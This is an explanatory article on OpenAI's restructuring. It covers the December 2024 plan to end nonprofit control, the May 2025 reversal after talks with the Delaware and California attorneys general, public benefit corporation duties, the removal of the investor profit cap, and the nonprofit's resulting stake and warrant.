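# OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep its nonprofit in control

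## OpenAI's structure before 2025 and the December 2024 plan

OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Since 2019 the charity has controlled a for-profit business that takes investors' money and does most of OpenAI's work. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan under which the charity would have given up that control. It dropped that part on 5 May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and investors would still get ordinary shares with no ceiling on their profit. The restructuring took effect in October 2025.

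### The charity and the capped-profit company

OpenAI's charity, called "the nonprofit" below, is OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit corporation that took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025. Its articles of incorporation give its purpose, which OpenAI calls its mission, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The articles also rule out "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of former OpenAI employees, law professors and nonprofit groups that opposed the restructuring, took its name from that clause.

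A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act for a given purpose or for given people. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must pursue long-term value for stockholders, while the nonprofit's directors must serve its mission. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which the coalition relied on, the Delaware Supreme Court held that those who control a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

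Donations funded OpenAI's early years. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, the post that set out the December plan, OpenAI (2024) reported receiving $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. Computing costs soon exceeded that amount. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the language model GPT-3 required more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. In 2019, OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion.

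OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) announced in *OpenAI LP* as a "capped-profit" company. The subsidiary started as a limited partnership and by 2025 was a limited liability company (LLC). Investors and employees held stakes in it. The nonprofit wholly owned a manager entity, OpenAI GP LLC, through which it had full power to manage the capped-profit company. The nonprofit's board could therefore change what the business did without having to persuade or replace a second board.

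In a follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted the central term of the operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC and binds its investors: the company's duties to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. In a large purple box at the start of investors' paperwork, OpenAI warned that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts.

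The profit cap limited what an investor could earn from the capped-profit company. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. Anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that this arrangement kept the company on its long-term mission. He listed the nonprofit's control, the directors' duty to the mission, the board's independent majority and the profit cap, and added that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft, the largest outside backer, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that did not cover AGI.

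### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, but a charity for the benefit of humanity has no named beneficiaries who could sue. English courts addressed this centuries ago by letting the attorney general, the Crown's senior lawyer, represent the public as the charity's ultimate beneficiary, and American states inherited the rule. The ALI Adviser describes this history and the limits of the attorney general's power in an excerpt from a draft restatement of charity law. An attorney general can investigate, issue subpoenas and go to court, but cannot take over decisions that the law leaves to the charity's directors.

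Although the details differ from state to state, *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), a handbook from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes state laws as consistent in giving the attorney general authority to protect charitable assets. Delaware has a precedent close to OpenAI's case in *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), a dispute over whether a trustee or an executive committee should run a large charity. While fighting the suit, the institute conceded that the attorney general could see to its proper administration.

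Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta both have a claim to supervise OpenAI, because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and holds its assets in California. Jennings's office said the beneficiaries it represents in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Under the 2019 structure, the attorneys general could hold the nonprofit's directors to its mission, and those directors managed the business. The attorneys general would therefore lose most of their power over the business if the nonprofit lost control of it.

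### What the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its certificate of incorporation. Section 362(a) of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's managers to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. It does not give priority to any of the three, whereas the capped-profit company was bound by contract to put the mission first.

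Enforcement is weak. A PBC's directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to help, so those people cannot sue. Stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A director who makes an informed and disinterested decision has met the duty unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of it.

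In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery issued its first written decision applying these rules to a change of control, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue that could lift two lenders' joint holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that directors who sell control must get the best price available, as they must at ordinary companies. The court dismissed the claims, holding that this rule does not bind a PBC's directors because it contradicts their duty to balance competing interests.

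The ruling partly addresses the fears of OpenAI's critics in 2025, since a PBC's board may turn down money to serve its public purpose. The same discretion also protects a board that favors money over that purpose. Nobody in the MPower case complained that the directors had neglected the public benefit, and according to Not For Private Gain, there was no known reported case as of May 2025 in which shareholders had enforced a PBC's public benefit.

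### The plan of 27 December 2024

OpenAI said its board was still evaluating the plan, with three objectives: to choose the structure best for the mission's long-term success, to make the nonprofit sustainable, and to "equip each arm to do its part".

Under the first objective, the capped-profit company would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and with the mission as its public benefit. OpenAI argued that rivals were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, that it again needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Ordinary shares give investors an uncapped claim on a company's profits on familiar terms, whereas returns on a stake in the capped-profit company had a ceiling that OpenAI negotiated with each investor, and ranked behind the nonprofit's mission.

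In its letter to Bonta five months later, OpenAI added that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. Investors had another reason to distrust nonprofit control. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), then reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff took his side. OpenAI blamed the unfamiliar form of the equity and did not cite the dismissal.

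For the second objective, the nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. OpenAI expected this to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. It gave no figure for the stake and did not mention voting rights.

The nonprofit would lose control under the plan's third objective. "The PBC will run and control OpenAI's operations and business", OpenAI wrote, while the nonprofit would hire a leadership team and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI justified the change by saying that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission".

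This argument is separate from the one about capital, and weaker. A company can issue ordinary shares and still let a single holder choose its directors, so the need for conventional equity did not by itself require the nonprofit to give up control. Not For Private Gain made this point in April 2025, and OpenAI's reversal a month later largely confirmed it by keeping the ordinary shares and restoring the nonprofit's control. The coalition also noted that the nonprofit's board could already consider investors' interests when doing so served the mission. The board could not put those interests ahead of the mission, and the move to a PBC would have removed that restriction.

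Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the December plan. The table below draws on that comparison and marks the points that OpenAI's post did not address.

| | Structure of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Management of the business | The nonprofit, through its manager entity | The PBC |
| Mission and profit | Mission first, by contract | Directors balance the two |
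| Attorneys general's reach | Extends to the business through the nonprofit | Stops at the nonprofit and its shares |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Post silent |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | Post silent |
| Charter promise to stop and assist | Binding on the business | Post silent |
| Returns above the profit cap | To the nonprofit | Post silent, though ordinary shares have no cap |

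The first row is OpenAI's own statement, and the next two follow from it and from Delaware law. Jennings's office also read the plan as removing the nonprofit from oversight of the for-profit business. The lower rows are weaker evidence, because OpenAI could have filled those gaps later with its own terms. The coalition was too harsh in writing that OpenAI had never committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, since the December post includes that in the plan.

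As a shareholder, the nonprofit could have voted its shares and, with 2% or more of them, sued to enforce the balancing duty. But shareholders do not manage a company. They elect directors and vote on fundamental transactions, and a holder without a majority of the votes cannot count on winning either kind of vote. The nonprofit could have stopped the release of a dangerous model itself under the 2019 structure, but under the plan it would have had to ask the PBC's board to do so.

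### First objections

The first criticism came within a day, from people who had worked on these questions at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of AI policy, saw "red flags", including the failure to explain who would hold which voting rights. Brundage also worried that a rich nonprofit focused on charitable work would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company". Jan Leike, who had left for the rival developer Anthropic that May after criticising OpenAI's safety practices, objected to the nonprofit's planned work in health care, education and science. Leike considered this much less ambitious than making AGI go well for everyone, and thought the nonprofit would do better to fund safety research and AI governance.

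Musk had sued OpenAI in August 2024, accusing it of abandoning its nonprofit founding, and had asked a federal judge to block the conversion while the case was pending. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In the last days of December 2024, Encode (2024), a youth-led advocacy group, announced a brief supporting Musk's request, with statements from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Encode argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing its say over a technology that OpenAI expected to transform society. If that is right, the fair valuation promised under the plan's second objective could not make up for the loss, because a charity with this mission cannot use the proceeds to buy back such influence.

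Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, also wrote to the court that week. According to Business Standard, she told the judge that a review of OpenAI's proposed changes was already under way.

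## The announcement of 5 May 2025 and what led to it

### Pressure from officials, charities and former employees

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, eleven weeks before OpenAI published its plan, after news that OpenAI intended to become a for-profit PBC. Her office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she had three aims from the start: the mission should come before the PBC's financial interests, the nonprofit should keep control of the PBC, and the nonprofit should get fair treatment in money and in access to technology. The December plan plainly did not meet the second aim. Her office gave this account in October 2025, after the negotiations were over, and it may make the early review look more purposeful than it was.

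Bonta was also investigating. In April his office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how the suit served California's public interest (Tong, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). California's charities wanted him to bring his own case. On 9 April, about 60 groups led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity filed a formal petition that obliged his office to respond (Bloomberg Law, *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge*, 2025).

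In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the petitioners asked Bonta to sue OpenAI, halt the restructuring, determine what the nonprofit's assets were worth and move them to one or more independent charities. They modeled this on California's approach in the 1990s, when it made nonprofit health providers that became companies fund independent foundations with the full value of their charitable assets. They accepted that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because it put the nonprofit's board in clear control. But they thought the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 proved that it could no longer protect the assets. They therefore had little faith in the body that OpenAI's May decision would leave in charge.

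Two days after the petition, twelve former employees asked the judge in Musk's case, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, for permission to file a brief (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). They argued that the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*). The judge refused permission because the brief made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court.

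The coalition Not For Private Gain sent its open letter to both attorneys general the same month. Goldman (2025) reported on it on 23 April in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*. Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter, including Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser who led the effort. The other signatories included three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and Geoffrey Hinton), Lessig and other law professors, and several advocacy groups.

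Not For Private Gain asked Jennings and Bonta to put thirteen questions to OpenAI. One was what had changed between May 2023, when Altman told the Senate that the nonprofit's control kept OpenAI on its mission, and September 2024. Another was whether the board had formally approved investments that depended on the restructuring. The coalition also asked the attorneys general to stop the plan, keep the nonprofit in control, and preserve the other safeguards of the 2019 structure, including the profit cap and the nonprofit's control of AGI. It also called for a board majority with no financial interest in the business, a dedicated staff and budget for the board, and the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision.

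The coalition spent much of the letter arguing, as Encode had in December, that no price could make up for lost control. A charity must use its assets for its own purpose, so the exchange has to advance that purpose as well as bring a fair price. The coalition compared the plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. It also pointed out that OpenAI proposed only to swap the nonprofit's financial interest for shares of equal value, so the nonprofit would get nothing for giving up control.

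OpenAI's best answer was that more funding would make it more likely to reach AGI before less responsible rivals. That helps humanity only if OpenAI is the better developer to get there first, and the coalition replied that the main reason to think so was the nonprofit's duty to the public. The coalition's argument for the value of control is persuasive, but it assumes that the board is willing to use that control. The coalition partly conceded this when it asked for a stronger board, noting that the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them.

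### Taylor's statement and Altman's letter

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) published *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, a short statement from Bret Taylor, chair of the nonprofit's board, followed by a letter from Altman to employees. Taylor said the nonprofit would continue to oversee and control OpenAI. The capped-profit company would become a PBC, which "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission". The nonprofit would control the PBC and be a large shareholder in it. The mission would stay the same, and the PBC would share it. Taylor wrote that the decision on control followed talks with civic leaders and "constructive dialogue" with the offices of both attorneys general.

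Altman began with the mission, writing that in OpenAI's early days many people there thought only a trusted few should have AI. He now wanted to make it available to everyone, with few restrictions, and called this "democratic AI". He described ChatGPT's service to its users as one of the most direct ways of fulfilling the mission. On this reading, OpenAI fulfills its charitable purpose better by serving more people, so raising money for computing power is itself charitable work, and the nonprofit has less to restrain.

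He then gave three aims for the new structure. The first was to secure the resources OpenAI needed to serve all of humanity, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. The second was to make the nonprofit the largest and most effective in history. The third was to deliver beneficial AGI, which included work on safety and making sure that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI".

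Altman repeated that the nonprofit would remain in control and pointed out that the rival developers Anthropic and xAI were also public benefit corporations (PBCs). Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead of capped-profit interests, because he thought the capped-profit structure suited a world with one dominant AGI effort. Independent financial advisers would support the size of the nonprofit's stake, and the nonprofit's resources would grow with the PBC. He expected the nonprofit to run programs in health, education, public services and science, but did not explain how it would use its control over the PBC, for example in decisions about releasing a model.

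Neither Altman nor Taylor mentioned that the December plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. Taylor called the announcement "an updated plan", and Altman wrote of the nonprofit's control, "That will not change."

On a call with reporters, Taylor said that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors and that at first they would probably be the same people who sat on its own board, according to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*. He declined to give the size of the nonprofit's stake. Altman told the reporters that OpenAI would remove the cap on investors' profits.

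Taylor also described the result as "extremely close" to the existing structure. Reuters' *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control* attributed the phrase to the blog post, but the published post does not contain it, so he probably used it on the call.

### The December and May plans compared

The table combines OpenAI's two posts with what Taylor and Altman told reporters in May.

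| | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The PBC runs and controls it | The nonprofit controls the PBC |
| Appointment of the PBC's board | Not stated | By the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's shareholding | Shares at a fair valuation by independent advisers; size not given | A large holding, in an amount that independent advisers support; size not given |
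| Mission | The PBC's stated public benefit | The same for the nonprofit and the PBC |
| Capital structure | Ordinary shares | Ordinary shares, with no profit cap |
| Nonprofit's own work | Charity in health care, education and science | Control of the PBC, and charity in much the same fields |

The May plan differs from the December plan almost entirely in control and the choice of directors. OpenAI kept the rest of the December plan, including the parts investors had asked for.

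Some press reports made specific claims about the size of the nonprofit's stake that OpenAI had not put in writing. ProMarket (2025) described the stake under the December plan as a minority, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reported in May that the nonprofit would be the largest shareholder. The nonprofit's eventual stake was 26%, just below Microsoft's 27% (California Insider).

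Taylor's "extremely close" fairly describes who would be in charge, at least at first. It is less accurate about money, since the 2019 structure capped investors' returns and the new one would not. It also omits a legal change. The nonprofit had managed the capped-profit company directly, but the PBC would have its own board with a balancing duty, and anyone on both boards would owe a different duty on each.

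OpenAI left open how secure the nonprofit's power to choose directors would be. Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, asked whether the nonprofit would have supervoting shares, which carry more than one vote each, or whether new investors could dilute its control. Selling more stock would weaken the nonprofit's power if it rested on ordinary shares, but not if the nonprofit had a special right to appoint the board. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time.

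Hedley also told Reuters that day that the announcement left unclear whether OpenAI's commercial goals would remain legally subordinate to its mission and who would own the technology it developed. Taylor and Altman did not mention the Charter's promise to stop and assist either. *Not For Private Gain* had therefore won its central demand and lost on the profit cap, and most of its other demands were unanswered. The plan also needed Microsoft's agreement, which OpenAI was still negotiating, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

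### Why the board changed course

The nonprofit's board made its decision in the first days of May. OpenAI's lawyers wrote on 15 May that the board had decided "this month", after deliberating, consulting civic leaders and engaging with both attorneys general. Jennings's office gave the attorneys general a larger role, writing that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta (Delaware Department of Justice). Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) also credits the talks, but it draws on Jennings's own statements and so adds little independent support.

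Both sides had reasons to describe the events this way. An elected attorney general benefits from the credit, and OpenAI, which still needed both offices not to object, benefited from looking cooperative. But they agree that the talks mattered, and the outcome is consistent with that. Jennings's office says that keeping the nonprofit in control was one of its aims from the beginning, and the main part of the plan that OpenAI dropped was ending that control.

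OpenAI's funding terms also strengthened the attorneys general's position. Axios reported that a funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank required OpenAI to complete a restructuring by the end of 2025. A lawsuit from either state could have made OpenAI miss that deadline, even if the state eventually lost. OpenAI therefore had reason to take any objection seriously, but Jennings's office did not mention any threat to sue, and the deadline alone is not evidence of how hard the two offices pushed.

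It is less clear whom OpenAI meant by "civic leaders", since the announcement named none. In April it had appointed a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work, including the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, former chief executive of the California Endowment, a health foundation. It had also asked many nonprofits for ideas, including the petitioners. The people publicly pressing OpenAI about control, though, were its critics. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, thought the open letter was plausibly a major cause. The timing allows for that, because the board decided within two weeks of the first press report of the letter. But Jennings had already been reviewing the restructuring for six months, and the letter may have strengthened an objection she already had.

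Altman reportedly told journalists that Musk's lawsuit had nothing to do with the decision, a claim Oreskovic openly disbelieved. As a defendant in the suit, Altman had an obvious reason not to credit Musk. O'Brien and Beaty noted that the judge had allowed some of Musk's claims to go to trial only the week before, but little besides the timing connects the suit to the board's vote.

Musk's takeover bid may have been another motive. In February 2025 his consortium offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and the petitioners used the bid to argue for a proper valuation. If the nonprofit kept control, OpenAI no longer had to defend a price for it, and OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the bid was irrelevant for this reason. That was convenient for OpenAI, but whether the board had it in mind is a guess.

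At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor testified that the bid had surprised him because a group of for-profit investors was trying to acquire a nonprofit (DW). He also said the new structure could attract a broad range of investment (California Insider). Neither statement explains why the board abandoned the December plan. The best-supported explanation is still that the talks with the two states led to the change, as both OpenAI and Jennings's office have said.

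### The attorneys general's first responses

Neither office approved the new plan in May. In a statement to WIRED that Axios quoted, Jennings said she would review it under Delaware law to ensure that it fitted OpenAI's charitable purpose and that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". The word "appropriate" left her room to ask for more than the power to appoint directors. Bonta's office said it was also reviewing the plan, and called it "an ongoing matter" (O'Brien and Beaty). Jennings's review lasted until 28 October 2025, when she announced that she would not object.

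## The end of the cap on investors' profits

OpenAI's May 2025 decision kept the nonprofit in control but ended the cap on investors' profits. The ordinary shares in the December plan had already implied that the cap would go, and Altman made this explicit in his letter in the May announcement, promising "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". In exchange, the nonprofit received ordinary shares. These are probably worth more than its old claim to profits above the cap if OpenAI becomes moderately profitable, but much less if it becomes enormously profitable.

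### How the cap worked

The first round capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI capped employees' stakes too, and expected to set lower caps for investors in later rounds. Microsoft did not take part in the first round, according to Fortune (2019), so its cap may have been different.

*The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the purpose of the cap. Brockman expected success to create far more value than any existing company had, "in which case all but a fraction is returned to the world". Others doubted that so high a cap would ever matter, and TechCrunch reported concern in 2019 that the structure was limited "in name only".

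OpenAI has not published the full terms of the profit cap. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, collects what is known about the later terms. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap for new investors. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. If that increase compounds, the cap would double in about four years. A cap that rises this fast leaves much less for the nonprofit, so any estimate of what the nonprofit lost depends on terms that outsiders cannot check.

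### A worked example

Under a hypothetical cap, investors could take at most $200 billion in total from OpenAI's lifetime profits. If those profits were P billion dollars, the nonprofit would get P − 200, or nothing if P were below 200. With a flat 26% share, the size of the stake it received in October 2025, the nonprofit would get 0.26 × P.

| Lifetime profits | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% share |
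|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| About $270 billion | About $70 billion | About $70 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $10,000 billion | $9,800 billion | $2,600 billion |

The nonprofit receives the same amount under both arrangements when P − 200 = 0.26P, where P is profit in billions of dollars. This gives P = 200 ÷ 0.74, or about $270 billion. For every dollar of profit above that, the nonprofit receives 74 cents less because of the change.

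The example omits several things:

- Employees also held capped interests, which ranked ahead of the nonprofit's claim and would raise the break-even point.
- The nonprofit had a small capped stake of its own, which would have paid it something even at low profits.
- New share issues dilute a 26% holding, though under the old structure each new investor also added a capped claim ahead of the nonprofit's.
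- The nonprofit received a warrant, a right to extra shares, which adds to its holding if OpenAI's share price rises far enough.

A rising cap would matter as much as any of these. If the limit doubled to $400 billion, the break-even point would double too, to about $540 billion.

### Why investors wanted the cap removed

Altman argued that the cap suited a world with one dominant AGI effort. His argument seems to depend on competition holding down profits. If no single company will earn trillions, the nonprofit loses little by giving up its right to profits above the cap.

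Lovely replied the same day, in Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, that a cap OpenAI would never reach should not trouble investors. Lovely argued that if investors were objecting to the cap, as press reports suggested, they must have seen a real chance that OpenAI would reach it.

Lovely is right that Altman's argument gives no reason to remove the cap, because a cap that never takes effect costs investors nothing. But investors could object to the cap without expecting enormous profits. Suppose, in the invented example, that lifetime profits have a 99% chance of being $150 billion and a 1% chance of being $10 trillion. In the likely case, investors do worse without the cap, getting $111 billion instead of $150 billion. Their average payoff still rises, from about $150 billion to $184 billion, because they gain so much in the unlikely case. The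 nonprofit's average falls from $98 billion to about $65 billion. Competition may make the $10 trillion case less likely, but in this example its probability would have to fall to about one in 190 for the nonprofit to break even on the cap's removal.

Later investors may also have had a more ordinary reason to object to the cap. If later caps really were in single digits, investors could expect to reach them without any company dominating AGI. For example, a stake bought at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, with a hypothetical cap of five times the investment, would reach the cap at a valuation of about $785 billion, ignoring dilution. By May 2026 OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026).

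A wish for simplicity probably also explains part of the demand. Because caps were negotiated separately, two investors who had put in the same amount could hold claims of different value, which makes the stakes hard to price, trade or list on a stock exchange. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidential papers for a possible listing. But simplicity justifies only the switch to ordinary shares, not the way they were divided, since OpenAI could have issued the same shares and given the nonprofit more of them.

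Luigi Zingales, a professor at the University of Chicago's business school, argued, in a passage quoted by Obsolete, that a cap of 100 times the capital invested "does not really constrain" OpenAI's ability to raise money. His argument is persuasive for the first round, but the multiple of 100 did not apply to later investors, who put in far more money.

An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) warned that without the cap, investors' expectations would push OpenAI to release systems faster and with less care. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further profit, unlike an ordinary shareholder. But until then, a capped investor wants profit as much as anyone, so the cap would have restrained investors mainly after OpenAI had become very profitable.

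### Investors' conditions and reactions

Investors in OpenAI's two most recent funding rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the nonprofit did not give up control by certain deadlines. OpenAI did not mention these rights in its May announcement. In Obsolete, Lovely predicted that investors would not use them, because they had accepted the new plan in return for the end of the cap.

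SoftBank's reaction supports this. Obsolete reported that SoftBank could reclaim $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed. Yet after the May announcement, its finance chief said on an earnings call that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. SoftBank may have cared more about uncapped shares than about who chose the directors, or it may have doubted that the nonprofit would use its power. The remark alone is weak evidence, though, because a finance chief has reason to reassure SoftBank's shareholders.

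Stronger evidence came in October, when SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment. According to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), the completed restructuring allowed this and other investments to go ahead on schedule. SoftBank was therefore willing to invest under nonprofit control, at least in its new form, once the cap was gone.

### The nonprofit's stake

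Under the old structure, the nonprofit's direct interest in the business was only about 2%, according to 2023 press reports cited in Not For Private Gain. But its right to all profits above the cap was potentially worth far more. In January 2025, while the December plan still stood, the stake under discussion for the nonprofit was reportedly worth $30 billion. The coalition put that at 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then raising money, or 19% at the earlier valuation of $157 billion.

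The figure rose sharply in September, when Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. OpenAI then exchanged the old interests for ordinary shares, which it called a recapitalization. When the exchange was complete, Taylor (2025) valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. They made up 26% of the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

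The final figure was larger partly because of OpenAI's soaring valuation, as Lovely noted, and partly because the nonprofit's percentage had risen. At the $340 billion valuation, a 26% stake would have been worth about $88 billion, nearly three times the amount reported in January. Pressure from the attorneys general may have contributed to the increase in the percentage, since Jennings wanted fair financial treatment for the nonprofit.

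New share issues will also dilute the nonprofit's percentage stake, as they did Microsoft's. According to OpenAI, Microsoft would have held 32.5% of the business without the company's recent funding rounds but ended up with about 27%. The nonprofit's holding can still gain value if the company grows.

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other US charity, according to its tax filing for 2025. This was made up of $140.2 billion in equity and rights to $26.8 billion in shares. The New York Times obtained the filing and reported on it on 1 December 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes that report at length. 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the report, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the holdings as equity and warrants, so the $26.8 billion is probably an estimate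 of the warrants' value.

The stake has almost certainly gained value since then. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, one of Microsoft's lawyers put it at $200 billion. Nearly all of this wealth is stock in one private company, so the nonprofit would have to sell shares to spend most of it.

### The warrant

A warrant is a contractual right to obtain shares at a set price. The nonprofit's warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the price is above that level at expiry, the more shares the nonprofit receives. A tenfold rise over 15 years is about 16.6% a year. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the recapitalization, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Selling new shares raises the company's valuation but does not by itself bring the warrant closer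 to paying out, because the warrant depends on the price of each share.

The warrant restores a little of what the cap did, since both give the nonprofit more only if OpenAI is extremely successful. The cap would have given it every dollar above investors' limits, whereas the warrant gives it an undisclosed number of shares. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a $5 trillion valuation. The nonprofit's 26% stake would then be worth $1.3 trillion, before dilution. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called OpenAI's silence on the number of shares conspicuous. OpenAI had still not disclosed the number in the second quarter of 2026, when PitchBook (2026) warned that investors could not work out how much the warrant would dilute them.

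Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed even where caution would serve the public better. The coalition feared that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board and can halt the release of a model. It described the trigger as a tenfold rise in the share price within 15 years, which would give the nonprofit a reason to reach that price early. But OpenAI describes the price as being measured when the warrant expires. If so, a high price in 2030 would earn nothing unless it lasted until 2040. The nonprofit could then lose everything in a disaster that ruined the company, but would lose little from a few months' delay to fix a safety problem if growth recovered.

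A weaker form of the objection still holds, because the warrant does reward growth. The 26% stake also rewards growth, as did the old right to profits above the cap, which paid out only if OpenAI became extremely profitable.

### Whether the exchange was fair

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimated that the restructuring moved hundreds of billions of dollars away from the nonprofit. According to Obsolete, thezvi thought control alone should entitle the nonprofit to between 20% and 40% of the company, before counting any profits above the cap. The argument about control would have been stronger against the December plan, because after May the nonprofit kept at least part of its control, so OpenAI did not owe it the full price for control.

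Lovely illustrated what the cap could have been worth using assumptions from the University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek. Those assumptions imply that OpenAI would be worth $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the overwhelming majority, whereas a 26% stake would give the nonprofit about $8 trillion. The difference is vast, but it has to be weighted by the probability of such an outcome, and the reported 20% annual rise in the cap would narrow it.

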